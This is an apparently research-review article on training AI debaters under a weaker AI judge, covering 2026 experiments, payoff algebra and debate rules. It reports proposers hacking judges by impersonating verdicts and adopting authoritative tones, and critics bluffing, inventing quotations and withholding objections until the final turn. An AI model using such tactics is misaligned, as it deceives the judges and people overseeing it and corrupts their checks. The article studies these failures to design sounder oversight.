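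The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them. The judge was the same model throughout, so the proposer must have found ways of writing that made it check less. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language did not prevent this.

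When a critic took part, the proposer did not develop the impersonation habit. It still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

Tricks of this kind also transfer easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the baseline and RLVR runs with only a fifth of the training problems. Reward on unseen problems fell in both runs, but it fell more under RLVR, where the model had to learn mathematics, than in the baseline, where it could learn to please the judge. They conclude that a fairly small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

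### How the critic won, and why it needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic was exploiting the judge's tendency to favour longer text. It could also tailor its attack because it read the solution before writing, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any critique.

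Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words by stating the limit in the prompt and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The experiments don't show how far above 150 words the limit could go before the critic takes over.

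Some errors take more than 150 words to explain. If the critic finds a subtle error but can't make it clear within the limit, the judge may accept a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed.

Under these limits, the critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or left unjustified, and this often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Quibbles sometimes won the critic a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

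The instructions had no lasting influence on the critic. One prompt told it that its primary duty was "to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and that it should confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Both prompts led to the same adversarial behaviour, which the payoffs reward.

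Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that their critics fell short of this ideal. The transcripts contained a lot of text in all capitals and many demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

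The team also ran two tests to see whether the critic could do better. In both, they held the proposer fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge resisted changing its verdict, or that its votes were too erratic for the critic to learn from. Improving the judge may therefore lead to better critiques than training the critic for longer.

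### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then deliberately weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself and had to rely on the debaters. They also tried a longer debate in which the proposer could reply to the critique.

Without a critic, the weakened judge was very easy to hack. The proposer again wrote comments on the judge's behalf, such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic made the verdicts track the truth better and the proposer more accurate, and adding a reply improved both further. With the reply, the proposer's accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the reply brought no gain with the normal judge.

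In one of these debates, the proposer had to find two numbers, one three-quarters of the other, that satisfy x^y = y^x. It solved the problem correctly and checked its answer. The critic found no error but urged the judge to "carefully examine" the calculus, implying it contained a mistake. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and restated what it proved. The judge ruled for the proposer in four sentences.

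The debaters' conduct did not improve, however. In two-turn debates with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. It made valid points mainly when the proposer had copied something incorrectly. In three-turn debates, the critic kept bluffing and the proposer replied in capital letters and made its own accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call this tentatively encouraging, though they had hoped for better conduct in the later turns.

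In three-turn debates with the weakened judge, the judge's reliability started lower than in two-turn debates with the normal judge but declined at a similar rate. Accuracy also ended up at a similar level, so the team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than how reliable the judge is at the start. A mediocre judge whose reliability holds steady can still rank right answers above wrong ones, though training will be slower.

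### Debaters told to mislead

To test whether the rewards could overcome instructions to deceive, the team told some proposers to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. In other runs, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict, defending incorrect solutions and attacking correct ones.

At first the proposer obeyed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but often clumsily. It once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Another time, it had to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root are all different when rounded down. Its method found no solution, but it answered 1024 anyway. In its reasoning, the judge first called 1024 the known answer to this competition problem, but then it recalculated the roots, found that the seventh and eighth both round down to 2, and rejected the answer.

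After enough training, the proposer ignored its instruction to mislead and solved problems normally. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. With the weakened judge and no critic, the misleading prompt even delayed hacking, probably because the model spent the first fifth of training learning to disregard it. The critic instructed to mislead kept inventing errors, and the weakened judge often accepted them. The proposer still improved about as much as with a normal critic.

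This was a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The only thing pushing the model to mislead was a sentence in its prompt, and following that sentence lowered its reward. A model that had acquired a hidden aim in earlier training could keep that aim while behaving well in debates in order to win them.

### Alternatives that did no better

A designer might hope to avoid the trouble of training two players. Kenton and colleagues tried several simpler methods.

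In one setup, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the better one and 0 to the other, in the hope that a correct solution would expose the faults in an incorrect one. But the proposer hacked this judge faster than the baseline judge, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In another setup, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The team suspects that the model put effort into formatting instead of mathematics.

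In preliminary runs, the team also tried debates that could end in a draw and debates against a critic that did not learn. Both did about as well as the baseline or worse, and the team concludes that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

Other evidence on that last point is mixed. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the one that scored best. Without a critic, this raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem, and also selecting for better critiques made no statistically significant difference. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of 20 samples applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run. An untrained critic may catch the tricks a proposer finds by chance but miss those the proposer has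 learned over thousands of debates.

### The critics that condemned every proof

Wells and colleagues used models that anyone can download. The debater was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B was also the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions.

In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. The team compared both versions with open consultancy, in which the judge rewarded a single proposer, and with RLVR.

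With the Llama judge, accuracy rose in every run. It ended lowest without a critic and highest under RLVR, with both versions of debate in between. With the Qwen judge, the methods ended with similar accuracy. That judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could help little. Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate without training the debaters, likewise found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

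In the long debates judged by Llama, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions as training continued, but the increase was slower.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that the proposal was incomplete or that "it fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". Wells and colleagues call this the spurious-critique strategy. In the long debates, the critic also learned what they call the back-stab. In its first turn it agreed that "the proposal appears correct", which gave the proposer nothing to rebut. Then, in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer, it declared that "the proposal is INCORRECT", and the judge usually sided with the critic.

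The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many of its correct answers, probably because of how the training program used the scores. For each problem, the program ran eight debates and reinforced the solutions that scored above the average of the eight. If the judge passes only 30% of right answers but 10% of wrong ones, right answers still tend to score above average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. False rejections slow this learning, but it fails only when the judge is equally likely to pass right and wrong answers.

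Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results. They ran each method only once, with a single random seed, and runs can differ by chance. They also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the proposer alone, which may have made debate look better than it is. They did not test which parts of their design produced the gain. They present the work as a sign that debate training can work, and they consider the critic's behaviour perhaps their most important finding.

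### Why one team saw less hacking and the other more

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | The debater still had much to learn | The debater had mastered most of them |
| Private reasoning | No fixed limit | 768 tokens |
| Critic's visible text | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens a turn |
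| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. In the DeepMind baseline, the proposer hacked the judge and the judge's accuracy fell, so a critic could help by preventing that fall. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy never fell, even without a critic. A critic could still help the proposer learn faster, but there was no collapse to prevent, and the most visible change was the critic's own hacking.

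Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. They argue that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered the MATH problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to give it something to learn. Easy problems also affect the critic, because when most solutions are correct, it rarely has a real error to report and can usually win only by inventing one. In the DeepMind debates, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even when the proposer was most accurate, so the critic had more chances to win by reporting a real error.

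The length limits probably mattered as well. The DeepMind critic could think at any length but had to keep its statements very short, which suits finding one error and stating it. The Qwen critic had little room to think but several hundred words to attack the solution, and it spoke twice in the long debates. The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite normally worked through a critique line by line, but after the DeepMind team weakened it, it accepted bluffs much as the Llama judge did.

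In both experiments, critics overwhelmed the judge, though the DeepMind critics did so when they had no word limit. Kenton and colleagues report less hacking than Wells and colleagues because they found a restriction that contained it, which Wells and colleagues had not yet done. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews both experiments and describes debate training as promising, but the exploitation of judges as still an open problem.

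The two set-ups differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. A direct test would be to repeat the long debates several times with a 100-word limit on critiques. Wells and colleagues estimate that one of their runs costs about $250, so this would cost little more than $1,000.

### Tasks without an answer key

Both teams chose mathematics because they could check the results, but developers want to use debate for work that is harder to check, such as research plans, summaries of long documents and judgements about competing values. Neither experiment shows that debate training would help with such work.

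Mathematical arguments are unusually easy for a judge to check. In the debate about the product of two sums, the judge could confirm the critic's objection by algebra. But a weaker model may be unable to verify an objection to a research plan, such as that the sample is too small or the question unimportant. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges would find it much harder on such tasks to tell flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones.

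The answer key also helped the researchers design the debates, because they could try a rule, see whether accuracy rose or collapsed, and adjust it. Some failures would be obvious without a key, such as a critic winning almost every debate. A gradual rise in false rejections, like the one with the Qwen judge, is harder to spot, because the proposer's score would also fall if the critic were finding more real errors.

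Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models on tasks that have no answer key, and using a more powerful AI judge that is not used in training as a stand-in for the truth. This would detect tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But if the same confident tone raises both judges' scores, the stronger judge's scores will show an improvement that isn't real.

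## Setting the roles, the payoffs and the rules of speaking

In the 2026 training runs, critics attacked correct answers because doing so raised their scores, and telling them to be honest had no lasting effect. A designer who wants better behaviour has to change how the debate is set up, starting with who argues for what.

### One proposal or two

In the 2018 design, both debaters propose an answer, while in the 2026 runs one proposed an answer and the other criticized it. When both propose answers, the result often gives little information about which answers are right. Suppose each debater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 49% of debates and both are wrong in 9%, so in 58% of debates correctness can't decide the winner. The judge still picks one, and training reinforces whatever influenced the choice, such as a confident tone. Two copies of the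 same model tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the 58%. This may be why Kenton and colleagues saw faster hacking when the judge only compared two solutions.

With a single proposal, the judge always decides whether that answer is right, but the critic has no honest way to beat a right answer. Rival proposals may still suit work such as research plans, where a judge may find it easier to choose the better of two plans than to decide whether one is good enough.

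### Assigned or chosen sides

Most early experiments assigned each debater a side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had one debater defend the right answer to a question about a story and the other defend a tempting wrong one. This let them compare how persuasive the same model was on each side.

Assigned sides can make debate look better than it is. Developers train their models to be honest, so a model that has to defend a wrong answer may concede. If it concedes every time, the judge is always right, but the experiment doesn't test a debater that tries to win. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same prompt, because a model that learns it is on the wrong side concedes more often. Assigned sides also require a list of candidate answers, which open-ended tasks don't have. If developers train on such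 debates, the model spends half its time practising arguments for false answers.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, tested models defending the answer they would have given anyway. In open consultancy, where the model argues alone, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued for the alternative, a format called open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. A model that defends its own answer is closer to a proposer in training than one that argues an assigned side, although nobody trained the debaters in this study.

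A debater that can choose its side may also pick the one it expects the judge to like. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four models and 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its view several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions that all four models answered consistently. They then told each model that it had to persuade a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. For example, if a model put a person's duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes.

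When given a description of the judge, all four models often switched to the side that judge would favour. Without one, they rarely departed from their earlier views. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, so an opponent does not reliably discourage switching.

The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But the judge also had strong leanings, choosing the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. A debater that can guess the judge's view therefore has a lot to gain.

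These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often a model would abandon an answer it knew to be right. Still, a designer can easily ask the proposer to commit to an answer before it learns anything about the judge. This helps less in training, because the proposer gradually learns the judge's preferences from its scores.

### What the proposer earns by being right

Suppose the proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Let a now be the chance that the judge rejects a wrong proposal, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. A right proposal earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns 1 − a, so by being right the proposer gains

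(1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b.

A harsh judge might reject 95% of wrong answers (a = 0.95) and 70% of right ones (b = 0.70). Right answers then score 0.30 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so being right still raises the average score by 0.25. If a and b are equal, right and wrong answers score the same on average, however good the judge looks on other measures.

A small gap also makes hacking more attractive. If p is the share of the proposer's answers that are right, its average score is

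(1 − a) + p(a − b).

With the harsh judge, one more percentage point of accuracy adds a quarter of a point to the score. A trick that makes the judge accept one more proposal in every hundred, right or wrong, adds a full point, as much as a four-point gain in accuracy. If b were 0.10, the same trick would equal a gain of only about 1.2 points. A judge that rejects too many right answers therefore slows the proposer's learning and also makes tricks more rewarding relative to accuracy.

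The values of a and b also change during training, because each depends on how the proposals and critiques are written, and both debaters are learning to write them differently. A designer who measures a gap of 0.25 at the start can't assume it will last.

### Why the critic always attacks

Suppose the critic scores 1 when the judge rejects the proposal and 0 when the judge accepts it. Assume also that the judge accepts whenever the critic concedes, so conceding scores 0. Attacking scores *a* on average against a wrong proposal and *b* against a right one. Both are above zero, so the critic does best by always attacking, whatever it believes about the proposal.

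The judge therefore can't tell from the mere fact of an attack whether the critic found an error, and has to rely entirely on what the critique says. This also explains why the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained stopped conceding.

### A fine for spurious attacks

One way to change this is to fine the critic for attacking a right proposal. Call the fine F and let c be the chance that some check catches the attack. The critic now earns b − cF on average when it attacks a right proposal, and nothing when it concedes. The fine deters the attack when

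cF > b.

With the harsh judge, b is 0.7. If the check catches one spurious attack in five, the fine F has to exceed 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. That is heavy when winning a debate earns at most 1, and such large, infrequent fines would make training noisy. If a better judge lowered b to 0.1, F would only have to exceed 0.5.

A bigger fine is not always better, because the critic is often unsure whether the proposal is right. Suppose it puts the chance of an error at q. It then expects to earn

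qa + (1 − q)(b − cF)

from attacking. With a fine of 4, attacking pays whenever q is above about 10%. With a fine of 10, q has to be above about 58%, so a critic that sees an even chance of an error would stay silent and the judge would never hear its doubts.

The check can also make mistakes in the other direction. Let d be the chance that it labels a valid objection spurious. A critic that is certain of its ground then has these average payoffs:

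| | The proposal is wrong | The proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| The critic attacks | a − dF | b − cF |
| The critic concedes | 0 | 0 |

To discourage false objections without discouraging valid ones, the fine F must be above b/c and below a/d. With the harsh judge, c = 0.2 and d = 0.05, so F can be anywhere between 3.5 and 19. If the check wrongly condemns 30% of valid objections (d = 0.3), the upper limit falls to about 3.2, which is below the lower limit, so no fine works. A designer therefore needs to measure both c and d before setting F.

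### Who catches the spurious attack

If the judge also has to identify spurious attacks, it will probably miss the ones that have just fooled it. If spurious attacks fool it 70% of the time, it can recognise at most the other 30%. Even if it correctly labels two-thirds of those, c is only 0.2. The most convincing spurious attacks would also escape the fine.

The proposer knows its own solution well and could point out false objections. But it would also call a valid objection false, especially if it received part of the fine, so someone would still have to decide whether it was right. If nobody received the fine, the proposer would lose that incentive, but it would still benefit from discrediting the critic.

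A stronger model or a human expert could check a random sample of debates. A perfect reviewer who reads one debate in five gives c = 0.2. In practice reviewers make mistakes, and if the same reviewer decides the fines throughout training, the critic will learn which false objections that reviewer misses. Changing reviewers makes this harder. It also helps if reviewers work out the answer before they read the critique, because they are then less likely to accept it uncritically.

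The critic could also avoid the fine by making objections that nobody can prove false. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues told any critic that couldn't find an error to point to the part that most needed the judge's attention, rather than call the solution correct. "Look carefully at the third step" can raise doubts about a sound proof but contains no false statement to punish. A designer could require a specific claim, such as which line is wrong and what it should be. That would shut out an honest critic that has good reason to doubt an answer but can't locate the error.

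Defining a spurious attack is also a problem. A critic may correctly point out a skipped step in a solution whose final answer is right. If the judge rules only on the final answer, a check based on the answer key would count this true criticism as spurious.

### Fines with an answer key

When developers know the correct answers, they can catch every attack on a right one. *ProCrit* (2026) describes a system that detects sarcasm in posts combining text and an image. A critic gives each proposal a score s, and one part of its reward is 1 − s if the proposal is wrong and s − 1 if it is right. If scores run from 0 to 1, the critic gets 0 for giving a right answer full marks and −1 for giving it zero. This part of the reward doesn't depend on persuading a judge, so a penalty much smaller than 3.5 is enough.

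On its own, this rule still encourages exaggeration. If the critic is 60% sure that a proposal is wrong, it expects to earn 0.2(1 − s), so it does best by setting s to zero, which condemns the proposal completely. The system also has another copy of the proposer revise its answer using the critique, and rewards the critique only if the revision brings a verifiable improvement. This gives the critic a reason to write a useful critique as well as give a number.

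In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a scientific question, then reconsiders after criticism. It gets the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and a smaller one for keeping a right answer. The largest penalty is for abandoning a right answer, and staying wrong brings a small penalty. *ReCrit* argues that rewarding every correct final answer equally would not distinguish useful corrections from unnecessary changes of mind. A debate designer could apply this by comparing the judge's verdict before and after a critique and giving the largest penalty to critiques that turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

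Both methods depend on known answers, so they don't solve the problem for tasks that lack them. A developer could mix questions with known answers into the training set and penalize the critic only on those, but they would need to resemble the other questions. If they are all about mathematics, for example, the critic may learn to be honest about mathematics and keep bluffing about research plans.

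### Turn order

A program can enforce some rules without anyone judging the quality of an argument. It can hide one speech until the other is finished, count words or look up a quotation. It catches every breach of these rules, so c, as used above, is 1.

Debaters can speak simultaneously or in sequence. In a simultaneous round, both write their speeches after reading only the earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second speaker also reads the first speaker's latest argument and can tailor its attack to it. If this is the last round, the first speaker cannot reply.

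Carro and colleagues compared the two formats, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing of models except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this advantage may come from how they assigned sides. The opening speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge with contrary views, and its opponent got the other side. The real judge wasn't given this persona, so the second speaker may often have had the side the judge preferred. The team also swapped which model opened, but this doesn't remove the problem.

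Human judges may have the opposite tendency. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. These readers chose the true culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. So the first speaker won about 60% of the time whether or not it was right.

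The first speaker in these debates also introduced the case to people who hadn't read the story, which may have shaped how they understood everything that followed. But there were only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first. If the first speakers happened to have the easier suspects to accuse, that could explain some of the difference. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that people and AI models have opposite biases, but they show that a designer shouldn't guess which position is stronger.

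Sequential turns cause a different problem when debaters are free to agree. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that models discussing moral dilemmas without a judge tended to adopt verdicts they had already read. When Claude spoke before GPT, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when GPT spoke first. A developer who treats agreement between two models as evidence should therefore collect their answers separately.

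Simultaneous turns prevent either debater from tailoring its attack to what the other says in that round, and they limit this kind of conformity. But an honest debater has to wait a round to answer a false claim, and it can't answer one made in the final round. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, adds that simultaneous speeches can be redundant or contradictory, which leaves more work for whoever combines them.

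A critic can't attack a proposal before reading it, so in a debate about a single proposal, the proposer has to go first and the critic second. After that, both could write their closing statements at the same time.

### Swapping the order

A judge may favor the speech it reads first, or the one it reads second, even when neither debater has seen the other's speech. Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. In some cases GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times, so the second reading is needed even when the judge is confident.

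Averaging the verdicts from both speaking orders prevents a debater from winning merely because of its position, but it doesn't make the judge more perceptive. If the judge always chooses the first speech, each debater gets half a point, which is fair but useless for training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that using both orders made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Swapping the order doesn't disadvantage honest debaters, but it doubles the amount of judging.

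Swapping the order of the speeches works only when the speeches in a round are independent. Carro and colleagues point out that a sequential debate makes no sense in reverse, because the second speech answers the first. The most they could do was run a new debate with the other model opening. Their follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous turns to avoid the second speaker's advantage and swapped the speeches within each round.

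### The last word and the right of reply

A critic that speaks last can withhold its accusation until the proposer can no longer answer, as the back-stabbing critics trained on MATH problems did. Simultaneous closing statements would not prevent this, because the proposer still wouldn't see the accusation in time to respond.

A better defence is to ban new objections from the final turn, so that a critic that found no fault in its first turn has no objection to repeat. Liu and colleagues used a similar rule, which let debaters reinterpret evidence in their rebuttals but not introduce more. But a ban also stops an honest critic from reporting an error it noticed late. It is also harder to enforce than a word limit, because someone has to decide whether a point is new or only a clearer version of an old one.

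Giving the proposer the last word protects right answers from false objections, but it also lets a proposer with a wrong answer explain away a true objection. In Kenton and colleagues' three-turn debates, the judge had to rule on the proposer's original answer, so the proposer could not escape criticism by switching to another one. This rule also prevented an honest proposer from correcting a mistake. The researchers prompted the proposer not to announce the outcome or recommend a winner in its rebuttal, presumably to keep it from writing the judge's verdict. The proposer may learn to ignore this instruction during training, so a designer would do better to have a program remove such statements.

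The evidence for longer exchanges is weak. Kenton and colleagues found that the reply helped only the weakened judge, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. Khan and colleagues got their best results with AI judges after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate in longer debates. They still chose three rounds because a debater can then criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.

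A right of reply is useful only if the honest debater uses it well. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the honest debater had not responded adequately to its opponent. Longer debates also give a dishonest debater more room to make new claims. One critique is probably enough unless a test with the intended judge shows a gain from adding a reply.

### Limits on length and on changing the subject

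A length limit prevents debaters from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues ran tournaments in which they requested arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer ones won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. In the main experiments, they requested 100 words and discarded any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. This rule is stricter than the proportional penalty that Kenton's team used, because a debater can't accept a penalty in exchange for extra words.

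The word limits also made the comparison with consultancy fairer. Over three rounds, two debaters with 150 words each per round can write 900 words in total, and so can one consultant with 300 words per round. If the consultant had also been limited to 150, debate might have done better only because the judge had more to read.

A tight length limit leaves honest debaters less room to explain and may also make judging harder. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire from Khan and colleagues, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. A limit that keeps a critic from overwhelming an AI judge may therefore be too tight for a human judge.

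Debaters can also avoid a real contest by drifting towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge nothing to decide. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters had to keep every argument consistent with a broader position. One question was about American policy in the 1970s on supersonic aircraft. The debater with the false answer, that the policy only supported exploratory research, also had to maintain that such aircraft had never existed.

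This rule keeps the disagreement clear, but it stops either side from conceding a valid point. It also commits one debater to a broad falsehood that may be easier to refute than the narrow one, so results under the rule could make debate look more effective than it is. A designer can write such positions only after working out how the candidate answers differ, which is often what the debate is supposed to reveal.

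### Verified quotations

Some debates concern a text that the judge can't read in full. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the stories were typically around 7,000 tokens long, and the judge saw only the parts the debaters quoted. Debaters put their quotations between special tags. A program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

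Checking quotations against the text prevents debaters from passing off invented quotations as real, which critics learned to do when they faced the weakened Gemini judge. The method would also work for mathematics, where the text is the proposer's solution and a program can check whether the critic quotes it accurately.

The program used by Khan and colleagues had two gaps. It ignored any quotation outside the tags, so a debater could put invented words between ordinary quotation marks and avoid the "unverified" label. It also ignored punctuation, which can change a quotation's meaning. If a story contained the line "The captain," said the mate, "is a liar," a debater could quote it as "The captain said the mate is a liar", and the program would verify it even though the quotation reverses who accused whom. A designer can close both gaps by checking everything in quotation marks and including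 punctuation in the check.

No such check can detect when a genuine quotation misleads because of what it leaves out. Khan and colleagues found that consultants with the wrong answer often picked passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have disproved it. An opponent can supply the missing passage if it finds it. Showing the judge a few sentences on either side of each quotation would help a little, but it would give the judge more to read.

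The rule also changes which skills honest debaters need. In the questionnaire, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotations. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and each of those debates could have more than one fault. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, sometimes overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. If judges trust only what a program can verify, a true answer that depends on the tone of a whole story may lose to a false answer that is easier to support with a quotation.

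## Choosing and instructing an AI judge

Rules about roles and speeches limit what the debaters can do, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer is right. In training it usually has no answer key, and it is often weaker than the debaters. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such a judge is easy to fool when it starts from the proposer's answer, and that telling it to be careful helps little. Making the judge work something out for itself helps much more, if it is able to.

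### Why a judge scores plausibility

A judge without an answer key can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can read the proposed solution and look for errors. Reading takes less work but misses errors that look correct. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models grading as solving the problem implicitly, so a judge with no other source of truth can grade an answer only as well as it could have produced one. A judge that has seen a proposed answer can grade much worse than its own solving ability would allow.

 

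In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on grade-school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself without an answer key. It was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and asked for a terse format, which held its accuracy to about 21% and left many wrong answers that it could accept as a judge.

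After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. The wrong answers it newly accepted were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, and on average they were shorter than the earlier ones. When Zhou used the answer key to reward correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth did not grow, so the judge's reward had caused the growth.

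Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. Changing the judge, or asking several to vote, therefore removes only part of the problem.

The damage depends on how often the proposer is wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it solved 84% of a similar set of problems, and the judge's pass rate was only nine points above that. But debate is meant for harder problems, where wrong answers are common.

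### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge already had instructions to solve each problem independently. Even with a firmer prompt to solve the problem before scoring and reject the answer when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The output format required two scores and an explanation, but didn't require the judge to state its own answer first.

Commit-first judging does force it:

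1. The judge receives the question and the proposer's solution.
2. Before comparing anything, it writes its own final answer in a fixed form.
3. The proposal passes only if the two final answers match.

With this rule, the same model accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, which is about one answer because the test had only 128 questions. But Zhou also ran a stricter version, in which the judge never saw the proposal, on all 1,319 test questions. In that version, the judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

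The rule works because a wrong proposal can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those questions. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate can be at most 7%. If a judge's false acceptance rate is higher than its error rate, it must be taking answers from the proposals, and a designer can detect this by comparing the two rates.

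Zhou then used the stricter version as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the proposer did not become more accurate. Preventing false rewards doesn't by itself teach a model to answer correctly, and even rewarding the proposer according to the answer key raised accuracy by only three points.

Some of the improvement may come from a higher token limit. In a repetition with a Gemma proposer, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems first could reason for up to 2,048.

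### Questions the judge cannot solve

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the handicapped proposer solved about 20%. The rule can fail badly when the judge is the weaker model, as it usually is in debate.

Let s be the share of questions the judge solves, and let m be the chance that, when the judge is wrong, a wrong proposal contains the same wrong answer. If s is the same whether or not the proposal is right, right proposals pass at the rate s and wrong ones at the rate (1 − s)m. By being right, the proposer gains on average

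s − (1 − s)m.

With s at 0.93, the gain is at least 0.86. A judge that solves one question in five rejects 80% of right answers, so the gain is only 0.12 when m is 0.1. If the proposer learns to predict the judge's mistakes and m rises to 0.5, the gain falls to −0.2, which means wrong answers score higher than right ones.

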